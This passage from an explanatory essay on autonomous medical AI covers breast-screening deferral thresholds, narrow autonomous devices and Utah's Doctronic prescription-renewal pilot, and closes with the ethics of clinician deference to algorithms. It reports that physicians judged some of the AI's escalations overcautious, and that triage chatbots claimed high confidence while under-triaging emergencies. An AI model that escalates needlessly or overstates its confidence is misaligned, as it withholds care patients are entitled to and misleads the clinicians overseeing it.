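The clinic therefore has to look for exceptions before it applies the score. Staff could ask every woman about lumps and other symptoms, and send those who report any to a clinician regardless of their score. This takes little effort, but it only works for exceptions that someone has anticipated. For example, staff would have needed a separate question about leg pain to find the symptom that pointed to spinal stenosis in the man with back pain.

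### Who sets the costs

Someone has to decide how bad a missed cancer is when choosing a deferral policy, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for a range of values, while CoDoC has a setting for the balance between sensitivity and specificity. The people who choose these values may not bear the consequences. A hospital saves the reading time, but the woman being screened suffers the missed cancer or the false alarm. If the hospital counts only the costs in its own budget, it will clear too many scans.

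The choice of threshold is easier to discuss as a trade-off than as a price. At the threshold of 0.0014, radiologists would have to read about 910 scans and raise about 27 false alarms to find one more cancer. Women who attend screening can judge whether that is worthwhile without putting a dollar value on anything. A public screening programme should choose the threshold openly, with their participation, and publish the decision, because otherwise the manufacturer would make the choice through its default setting.

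A single threshold can also hide unequal effects. Suppose the program gives a group of scans a 0.001 probability of cancer, and one in 1,000 does show cancer. The average is correct, but the true probability could be 0.0005 for 80% of the women and 0.003 for the other 20%. On the earlier figures, radiologists should read the scans of that 20%, but the hospital would clear them based on the program's estimate of 0.001. The hospital would find this error only by checking each group separately.

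The evidence on subgroups is fairly encouraging so far. MASAI's gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. In the British data, the AI had significantly lower specificity than the human reader for women over 70. CoDoC recovered much of this loss by passing more of these women's scans to radiologists, even though it had no information about age. It still did not outperform the reader in that group. A programme could leave all scans from women over 70 to radiologists until the software improves.

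### Clinicians who see only the hard cases

Learning-to-defer methods usually assume that clinicians will perform on the cases left to them as they did before, and Amin and colleagues note that these methods take human decisions as given. Dvijotham and colleagues found that CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every individual reader, including readers whose decisions it had not learned from. But the readers made those decisions during ordinary work, with the usual mix of easy and hard scans, rather than on only the scans CoDoC would leave to them.

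Deferral changes that mix. If a program clears two thirds of the scans and almost none of the cancers, the share of cancers among the remaining scans triples, for example from 6 to 18 per 1,000. Radiologists who come to expect more cancer may find more of it and raise more false alarms, so the *s* and *f* in the clearing rule may no longer hold. The time savings may also shrink. If each remaining scan takes twice as long to read, radiologists save one third of their time, not two thirds.

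Trainees could lose the most, because they learn what a normal scan looks like by reading thousands of them, and a program that clears the easy ones removes most of that practice. A hospital needs a random sample of cleared scans to check the program's probabilities, and reading those scans could give trainees some of the practice back. The hospital should mix them into the ordinary queue without labels, because a radiologist who knows that the program has cleared a scan may look at it less carefully.

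## Systems that act without a clinician's review

In a few areas of medicine, software already treats or clears patients before a clinician has looked at the case. In the breast-screening trials, by contrast, no woman received a normal result from an AI alone.

| System | What it decides alone | When it hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | How much insulin a pump gives over the next few minutes | If the glucose sensor fails, the pump returns to a preset rate and alerts the patient |
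| Diabetic eye screening | Whether a photograph of the retina shows more than mild damage | Positive results and unusable photographs lead to an eye specialist |
| DERM, for skin lesions | Whether a mole or spot is harmless enough to discharge the patient | All other patients see a dermatologist or have one review their images |
| Reporting of normal chest X-rays | Whether an X-ray is clearly normal | A radiologist reads every other X-ray |

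### Four devices with narrow tasks

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin. An automated delivery system connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and a program adjusts the dose about every five minutes, or about 288 times a day, which is far too often for a clinician to approve each change. A clinician chooses the initial settings, and with most systems the patient still has to enter meals.

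*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) assigned 168 people to an automated insulin system or to a pump and sensor without automation. The share of the day that patients spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. The sensor soon shows whether a dose was too high, so the automated system can reduce the next one.

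Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment can save a patient's sight. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the photographs. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) had tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Its sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 91%, with a specialist reading centre as the reference standard.

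If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild damage, the program would find 87, miss 13 and raise about 81 false alarms. The 13 would be told to come back in a year. Because the disease usually progresses slowly, the next screening is another chance to find it.

A program with these error rates can still find more disease than specialists do if few patients ever visit a specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested this in the ACCESS trial with 164 young people who had diabetes. All 81 in the AI group completed an eye examination at their diabetes clinic. The clinic referred the other 83 to an eye specialist, and only 22% of them completed an examination within six months. At those rates, the program would find 87 of 100 cases, while a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22. The trial measured completed examinations rather than saved sight, and 9 of the 25 young people with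 an abnormal AI result did not then see a specialist.

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions after a GP has referred a patient for suspected cancer. A member of staff photographs the lesion through a magnifying lens, and the program classifies it. In early NHS deployments, dermatologists also checked the lesions that DERM had called benign. In May 2025 NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS, supported DERM's use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on its accuracy on black and brown skin. A wrong discharge is more dangerous here than in eye screening because no follow-up is scheduled, so the patient has to notice a change and return to the GP.

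ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays by itself. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool for this task on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The tool cleared as normal 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. About one in 13 of the X-rays it cleared showed something abnormal, though only one of the 10 was critical. Radiologists' ordinary reports had missed far more abnormalities. The tool's main limitation is that it would save little work, since it cleared fewer than one X-ray in ten.

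### What Utah allowed Doctronic to do

The software in a Utah prescription-renewal pilot has a broader role than these devices because it questions patients and covers many diseases. Doctronic, the company behind the pilot, runs a website where a chatbot answers health questions and patients can pay for a video visit with a doctor.

Utah has a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme that lets officials temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test AI. Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025 and announced the service in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

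Under the agreement, the state's licensing division does not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal. It also waives some telehealth rules. The division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, if the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. In the later phases, the named prescriber could therefore be someone who has never seen the renewal. The agreement leaves federal law, privacy law and injured patients' legal remedies in place.

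Suppose a woman has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity online and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle. Doctronic, an AI chatbot, checks the name and dose, then looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network for prescription data. It asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy.

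If Surescripts lists a different dose, or the patient's case is complex, the AI passes the renewal to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

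The questions cannot replace every check. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. If the woman has no blood pressure cuff at home, she may believe and report that the drug is working when it is not.

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
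|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic provides decision support in phase one and becomes autonomous only in the later phases. Press accounts of the phases differ. For example, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean many more reviews.

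### Five months of results

The state released data from the first five months in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

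| The AI's decision | The physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overcautious | 87 |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician looked at the renewals for which the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two approved 97% of recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither approved on the information the AI had collected.

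The 97% is generous because the second physician apparently looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If two physicians each independently approved 91% of renewals, 99% of renewals would have at least one approval, but only 83% would have both.

Doctronic's own physicians judged the AI, and the sample was small. They could see the AI's recommendations, so over-reliance on them may have raised the agreement rate. The state has since started an independent review, which would be more informative if the reviewers decided each case before seeing the AI's answer and could question some of the patients themselves. A physician who reads only the AI's notes cannot know that a patient would have mentioned black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, if asked.

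Agreement rates also give every disagreement the same weight. A physician who wants a routine cholesterol test before renewing a statin lowers the rate as much as one who notices that a man on a blood thinner has recently had a bleeding ulcer. Doctronic therefore rated the risk in its disagreements separately. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after the launch, reports ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

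Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Some of the 87 overcautious escalations would then become renewals, but some of the 193 escalations that physicians thought were right might too.

### How many cases would show that serious harm is rare?

Like AMIE's 100 conversations without a stop, even perfect agreement on a few hundred cases would say little about rare harms. The same calculation works for any rate *p* of serious harm if the cases are independent. We can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* if the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is no more than 5%:

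(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995. When *p* is small, *n* is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

| Cases without serious harm | Highest harm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 (the end of phase one) | 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 (the end of phase two) | 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows assume one renewal per patient. If Doctronic renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, a harm rate of 1 in 420 would mean about 240 seriously harmed patients. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases if the test found no serious harms, and about 4,700 if it found one.

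A low overall harm rate can hide a high rate for a single drug. If 3,000 harm-free renewals were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would have about 16, and a harm rate as high as 17% would still be plausible for any one of them. If 60 of the 3,000 were for blood thinners, a rate of almost 5% would still be plausible for blood thinners. Doctronic could test the riskiest drugs separately and keep physicians in charge of them for longer.

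Repeat customers add less evidence than new ones. Three renewals for one healthy man, for example, provide less evidence than one renewal each for three people. Fierce Healthcare quotes the other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, as saying that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Changing the AI also weakens the evidence, because the earlier cases were handled by a different version.

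The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harm. Doctronic has to report bad outcomes of which it "becomes aware", but a woman who bleeds six weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic. Reviewing 10% of the chat records would not reveal the bleed either, because it happens after the chat has ended. The state could learn much more by linking renewals to hospital admissions and deaths over the following months.

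### The case for the pilot and the board's request to stop it

Utah's main argument is that patients cannot get enough appointments. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of every Utah county except five. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, who expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035. Withholding a renewal can also put a patient at risk, because they may run out of tablets while waiting for an appointment.

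Pavelle says that patients' failure to take their medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that friction in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Even if both figures are right, they do not show how many deaths Doctronic could prevent, because his examples of friction include drugs patients cannot afford. The state's office acknowledged on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. It had planned to measure most benefits in later phases, after establishing safety.

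In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after the launch. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each renewal, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared. The chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months, and gave the example of someone on a blood thinner who develops a stomach ulcer.

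The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. The physician's review is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it does not justify phases two and three, which remove that safeguard. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians objected specifically to letting an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

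A fair assessment must also consider how carefully physicians renew prescriptions now. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often do so without any contact with the patient. An AI that asks about eight topics could be more thorough than a doctor who glances at a request between appointments. But the doctor may have the patient's diagnoses and blood test results, while Doctronic relies largely on what the patient reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

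Becker's reports that Oskowitz has called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The pilot cannot support that claim because it has no comparison group. The board's warnings of harm and the company's promises of benefit will remain predictions until the state tests them, which it could do by randomly assigning requests to Doctronic or to ordinary renewal and comparing missed doses, emergency visits and deaths.

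### Accountability, scope and federal law

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, discusses the pilot in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, but that right does not determine whether the company, the named prescriber or someone else would be at fault. According to Becker's, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard. This makes compensation more likely but does not establish who would be at fault.

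Her second concern is *scope creep*. Once an institution has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it considerably without the scrutiny that the first version received. Doctronic already hopes to add drugs to its list, including GLP-1 drugs for diabetes. The agreement gives some protection, since the AI may renew only listed drugs and the state must approve changes to the proposal in writing. The state might find it harder to notice an adjustment that makes the AI approve more requests for the same drugs.

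A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, a problem that Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh raised in the New England Journal of Medicine and that Gerke explains in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. If Doctronic's AI is a medical device, it would typically need FDA review before use, and it does not appear to have had one. Federal law also requires a prescriber "licensed by law" to authorise a refill, which on Gerke's reading probably means a human. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to prescribe under certain conditions.

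The existence of that bill supports her reading but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes spell out what a law already permits. The FDA declined to comment when the pilot began and said the matter was outside its remit. Doctronic regards its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. If both are right, a system that makes treatment decisions could avoid federal review as a device while the state waives the licence it would require of a doctor.

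### Where the pilot stands

Pavelle confirmed to Fierce Healthcare that physicians were still reviewing every renewal in August 2026, seven months after the launch. AP had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from its list. One of them treats irregular heartbeats, according to AP. The HealthDay article did not report that physicians had stopped reviewing each renewal.

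The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October, and Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year. According to the latest confirmed information, this experiment, the best known in autonomous prescribing, has not yet tested prescribing without a physician's review. In the published results, physicians checked the AI's recommendations before they took effect.

The state has meanwhile gone beyond renewals. In October 2026 it announced three more pilots:

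| Company | Task | Early review |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions of eight acne creams and gels | Physicians check the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards |
| August AI | Renewals of about 148 drugs for chronic conditions | Prescribers check renewals beforehand, then afterwards in later phases |
| Expect Fitness | Exercise plans for pelvic floor problems | Physical therapists check the plans in the first phase |

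Gerke and her co-authors had warned that AI renewals could lead to AI issuing first prescriptions, and nine months after Doctronic's launch, AI began issuing them. Nolla has a separate agreement with the state, rather than an extension of Doctronic's permission, and covers a less dangerous set of drugs, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the pilot excludes severe acne and pregnant patients, and the company must report adverse events within 24 hours.

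Even if none of Nolla's first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate of such harm could plausibly be as high as 1 in 170. That rate may be tolerable for a rash but not for a fatal bleed, so the number of cases a state requires should depend on the worst harm the drugs can realistically cause.

Utah also appears to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met the licensing board before receiving approval, and a physician the board chose will oversee the prescription reviews. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's programme has clearer liability provisions, better links to health records and a third-party evaluation. These changes address several criticisms of the Doctronic agreement. August AI and Expect Fitness also need written approval before they reduce human oversight, so reaching a certain number of patients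 is not enough.

### Should an AI need a licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to an AI. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants common standards for deciding when an AI is ready, much as doctors must complete years of training and exams. He told AP that Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch. The only publication about Doctronic's technology at the time was the company's own paper, not independently reviewed, on 500 telehealth consultations. It measured how often the AI's diagnoses matched doctors', but diagnosis is a different task from renewing a prescription.

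Bressman compares today's rules for medical AI to the haphazard medical training of the early twentieth century, before schools and boards agreed on national standards. The comparison fits the problem he describes well. If Utah, Texas and Wyoming each waive different rules, a company can start in the state that requires the least evidence.

Other supporters of licensing want it because they favour wider use of AI. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from one such supporter, a think tank called the Cicero Institute. Its health policy director, Adam Meier, attributes much of the resistance to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping work that only they may do, but that does not make Smith's example of the bleeding ulcer less realistic. A licence could raise the standard of evidence or merely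 remove a legal obstacle, depending on what a company has to prove to get one.

A doctor's licence would also be a poor model in some respects. It covers almost all of medicine because regulators trust a doctor to know when a case is beyond her. It lasts for years because her abilities will probably change slowly. An AI may change overnight, and if it misunderstands an interaction between two drugs, it may repeat the mistake for every patient who takes both. An AI licence would therefore resemble the approval of a device more than the licensing of a person. It would have to name the tasks and version it covered, require new tests after important changes, and lapse if the company stopped reporting outcomes.

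### Can general-purpose agents meet the same conditions?

The accepted autonomous devices have a narrow task, a measurable outcome, a safe fallback and some form of monitoring. Doctronic's renewals meet these conditions only in part:

| | Insulin delivery | Eye screening | Doctronic's renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The next dose of one drug | One disease in one type of image | About 190 drugs for many diseases |
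| Outcome | Glucose level within hours | Damage that a specialist can confirm | Bleeds, strokes or relapses, perhaps months later |
| Fallback | A preset dose | Referral to a specialist | A physician, though the patient may run out of tablets |
| Monitoring | A sensor that measures continuously | Repeated screening | Reviews of records, and the harms that someone reports |

Doctronic is weakest on outcomes and monitoring. The state could improve both without changing the AI, for example by starting with drugs whose effects patients can measure at home. A week of blood pressure readings gives the AI much better evidence than a patient's report that she feels fine.

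Each condition for acting without a clinician's review is harder for general-purpose medical agents to meet. MIRA, the agent that the Dresden team tested on emergency records, could choose from more than 85,000 options. No trial could test each option often enough to rule out a rare, serious error. The outcome that counts as success also varies by patient, and may be an accurate diagnosis or a death without pain.

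Handing over a case is also difficult, because the agent has to recognise that the case is beyond it. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) considers this ability one of the main requirements for unsupervised prescribing. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test lacked it, since they rated their confidence as high even when they under-triaged emergencies. A hospital should therefore not leave the handover entirely to the agent's judgement. Fixed rules outside the model, such as Utah's ban on controlled substances, can stop the agent whatever it concludes.

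With such rules, a hospital can still use a general model for narrow tasks. It could let an agent renew blood pressure drugs for adults with normal kidney tests and recent readings, and send everyone else to a physician. If that went well, it could add a second task with its own outcome measure and fallback. Evidence from the first task would be of little use in judging the second, because an agent that handles lisinopril safely may still mishandle a blood thinner. To show a serious harm rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of 20 tasks, the hospital would need about 60,000 cases in total without a serious harm. An update to the underlying model could affect all 20 tasks at once.

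## Whether a clinician should defer to a more accurate system

A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small blood clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. The patient has kidney disease and has had internal bleeding before. A program recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would withhold them and watch the patient closely.

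Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, invented this program, but the dilemma is real. Up to 30% of people with an untreated clot in the lung die. Very small clots may not always need treatment, though, especially in people who bleed easily, and the guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. The invented program performs about as well as clinicians. If it performed better, there would be a simple argument for following it:

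1. The program is more accurate than the clinician on cases of this kind.
2. The clinician cannot reliably tell when it is wrong.
3. The more accurate judgement serves the patient best.
4. Nothing else outweighs this.

The clinician should therefore adopt the program's output. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, defend a version of the argument for deference. They say that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read a brain scan should adopt an expert's opinion, and that if a system outperforms the expert, the practitioner should adopt the system's opinion instead. They qualify this with "everything being equal" and assume a future system that no longer has today's problems and has more information than the best human experts. Their argument therefore doesn't apply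 to a program on sale now until someone shows that the program fits this description.

### Which cases are "of this kind"?

A program can be more accurate on average and still be worse for the patient in the room. Suppose a hospital compares a program with its clinicians on 1,000 diagnoses:

| Patients | Program right | Clinicians right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people over 80 with kidney disease | 65 (65%) | 75 (75%) |
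| 900 others | 855 (95%) | 765 (85%) |
| All 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 840 (84%) |

Clinicians who always defer get 80 more diagnoses right than clinicians who never do. They would get even more right, 930, if they relied on their own judgement for the first group and deferred on the rest.

A patient's *reference class* is the group we use to judge how reliable a program is for her, and every patient belongs to many such groups. An 83-year-old woman with kidney disease belongs to the 1,000, to the 100, and perhaps to a group of four who also take steroids. If the program was right about three of those four, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. A hospital should therefore use the narrowest group that still contains enough patients for a comparison. It should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because a clinician who dislikes the program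 could otherwise pick a group in which it did badly.

The comparison also has to give clinicians the information they normally have. Bjerring and Busch describe a program that recommended referrals from retinal scans and made errors in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. The gap narrowed considerably when specialists could also see the patient's history and clinical notes. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that a junior clinician, who may have less information, might have a stronger obligation to follow the program than an experienced one.

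### Too many broken legs

The classic objection to the second premise is Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has broken his leg and will not go. Similarly, a program might recommend penicillin for a woman whose allergy to it is missing from her record. If she tells her doctor that penicillin made her throat swell last year, the doctor should overrule the program, however accurate it usually is.

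The usual objection to letting clinicians override a more accurate system is that people see too many exceptions. If a formula predicts that a man will go out, a plaster cast on his leg is a good reason to ignore it, because the cast is easy to verify, the formula did not include it, and it almost certainly keeps him at home. A clinician's impression that a patient looks frail is a much weaker reason. The program may already have counted her age, weight and blood results, and many frail patients do well on the standard treatment.

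Suppose a program makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and 20 of the errors are true broken legs. A doctor thinks she sees a broken leg in 100 patients, including all 20 real ones.

| What the doctor does | Program errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrules the program | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrules it in all 100 cases | At most 25 | 75 | At least 130 |
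| Overrules it in the 25 cases where she has verified a decisive fact | 18 | 7 | 69 |

The doctor in the last row does best despite missing two real broken legs. The objection is therefore a good reason not to defer always, but it justifies far fewer exceptions than most people would like to make. In trials of AI advice, clinicians often rejected correct advice, which is some reason to be cautious about making exceptions.

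Unjustified overrides can also do serious harm. Pozzi and colleagues could not point to a documented medical case, so their example is a rollercoaster accident at the British theme park Alton Towers, where five people suffered serious injuries after a human overruled a computerised safety system.

Often the clinician knows no special fact about the case, only that she and the program disagree. The philosopher Thomas Grote and the neuroscientist Philipp Berens discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. Pozzi and colleagues report that Grote and Berens find it hard to say how much weight the algorithm deserves when nobody knows how it reached its result. They still think deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", because the algorithm probably learned from several expert clinicians.

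Whether it is reasonable to defer depends on both error rates. If the program is right about 90% of lesions and the dermatologist about 80%, and their errors are independent, then in 1,000 yes-or-no cases both are right in 720, only the program in 180, only the dermatologist in 80, and neither in 20. They disagree in 260 cases, and the program is right in 180 of those, or 69%. When they disagree, the dermatologist should therefore lean towards the program's answer but be much less sure of it than its 90% record suggests. If she were as accurate as the program, it would be right in only half of their disagreements, and its record would give her no reason to defer.

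This is also why it is a mistake to treat the program as an authority in the strong sense. Pozzi and colleagues cite the philosopher Arnon Keren, who holds that an authority's word is a reason to disregard one's other evidence. But a 69% chance is a reason to look for more evidence, for example by taking a biopsy.

Deferring can also do harm that isn't visible in any single case. Kempt and colleagues, drawing on Grote and Berens, worry that doctors who expect a program to contradict them will propose fewer risky diagnoses, meaning those of rare diseases. If that happened, the program's advice could make doctors less precise overall.

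### Two patients with the same prognosis

The third premise is most plausible for diagnosis. Whether there is a clot in the artery is a matter of fact, and a patient is usually better off if her doctor gets it right. A recommendation to treat also depends on how bad the possible outcomes would be for her. Pozzi and colleagues note that "accuracy" is less applicable to such recommendations, partly for this reason.

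Suppose a man and a woman both have a small clot in the lung, and a perfectly accurate program gives them the same risks for the next three months:

| | Dangerous new clot | Major bleed |
|---|---|---|
| With blood thinners | 1% | 6% |
| Without blood thinners | 4% | 2% |

In this invented example, a blood thinner lowers the risk of a clot by three percentage points and raises the risk of a bleed by four. If a clot is *C* times as bad as a bleed, the drug is the better choice when 3*C* > 4, or *C* is above about 1.33.

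The man watched his brother die of a clot and considers a clot twice as bad as a bleed. If a bleed counts as a loss of 1, his expected loss is 0.08 with the drug and 0.10 without it, so he should take it. The woman spent weeks in hospital after a bleed and considers the two equally bad. Her expected loss is 0.07 with the drug and 0.06 without it, so she should not take it. A program that recommends the same treatment to both is wrong for one of them, even though its predictions are as accurate as possible.

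Defenders of deference can reply that patients should enter how bad they consider each outcome, so that the program could recommend blood thinners to the man and monitoring to the woman. That would be an improvement, and it would answer part of the worry about "computer paternalism" that *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* attributes to the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall. But few people arrive in an emergency department able to put a number on how bad a clot would be compared with a bleed. Many work out what they want by asking what a bleed would be like and whether they could still look after a husband with dementia. Until someone has had that conversation with the patient, the program has no reliable number to use.

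The doctor and the program may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the facts. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a program's recommendation of blood thinners and a doctor's preference for monitoring can both be ways to avoid risk. Blood thinners are meant to prevent a clot, while monitoring avoids the bleeding they can cause, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either prediction is wrong.

### Following a program that nobody can explain

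The fourth premise is that nothing outweighs accuracy, and the most common objection to it is that the system is opaque. Bjerring and Busch call a system a *black box* if we can control its inputs and observe its outputs but cannot explain why the inputs lead to the outputs. Training a modern neural network adjusts millions of numerical weights, and a doctor can learn nothing about her patient from a list of them.

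The philosopher Alex John London, whom Bjerring and Busch cite, thinks medicine can accept systems whose workings doctors don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore wants hospitals to test each program rigorously for one specific task and to use it only for that task. He calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

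A program that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a hard case for this view. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The ranking matched the records because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have discharged people in great danger. *Clinical applications of machine learning algorithms* treats mistakes like this as a warning against naively accepting a black box's output. London replies that the program correctly predicted who dies under current care, which is different from identifying who needs care.

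London is right about what went wrong, but his answer supports the case for explanations more than it seems to. The program would have passed any accuracy test on the old records, since its ranking fitted them. A trial of the new use would have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after some patients had died. A doctor who could see that the program treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would have asked why immediately. Explanations are therefore useful as a check before a trial, even if a well-tested program doesn't need one for every patient.

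In reply to the charge of prejudice, *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time alone and ignore a 94% accurate black box in half of all cases. They will be right about 87% of the time, so a simpler program with 90% accuracy would serve patients better if doctors always followed it. This argument depends on doctors' habits and would no longer hold if they came to trust the black box.

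Bjerring and Busch raise a different problem, about consent. They distinguish two ideals of patient-centred medicine. The first is to treat patients as people with their own values. They see no obvious conflict between this ideal and relying on AI, because doctor and patient can reject a recommendation that clashes with those values. The second is to make patients equal partners who understand and discuss the reasons for a decision. A doctor who follows a black box cannot share reasons she doesn't have, so she violates this ideal when she meets her obligation to follow the better system.

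The conflict is real but narrower than it first appears. The patient with the clot needs to know whether the estimate took the earlier bleeding into account, but doesn't need to know how a neural network calculates, just as people can consent to taking aspirin without knowing its chemistry. If nobody can find out whether the bleeding was included, the doctor cannot tell whether it is a reason to depart from the estimate or something the program has already counted. A modest explanation may be enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) mentions methods as simple as highlighting the relevant text or listing measurements that are within limits.

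The clinician's own know-how might also be a reason not to follow the program. Bjerring and Busch allow that it could "excuse" her from following it. Pozzi and colleagues object that this wording treats her know-how as inferior from the start, although years of practice can teach a doctor things that are hard to put into numbers. A hospital can test which deserves more trust by having doctors write down their hunches before the outcome is known, then counting how often the hunches were right when the program was wrong.

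### Asking another physician

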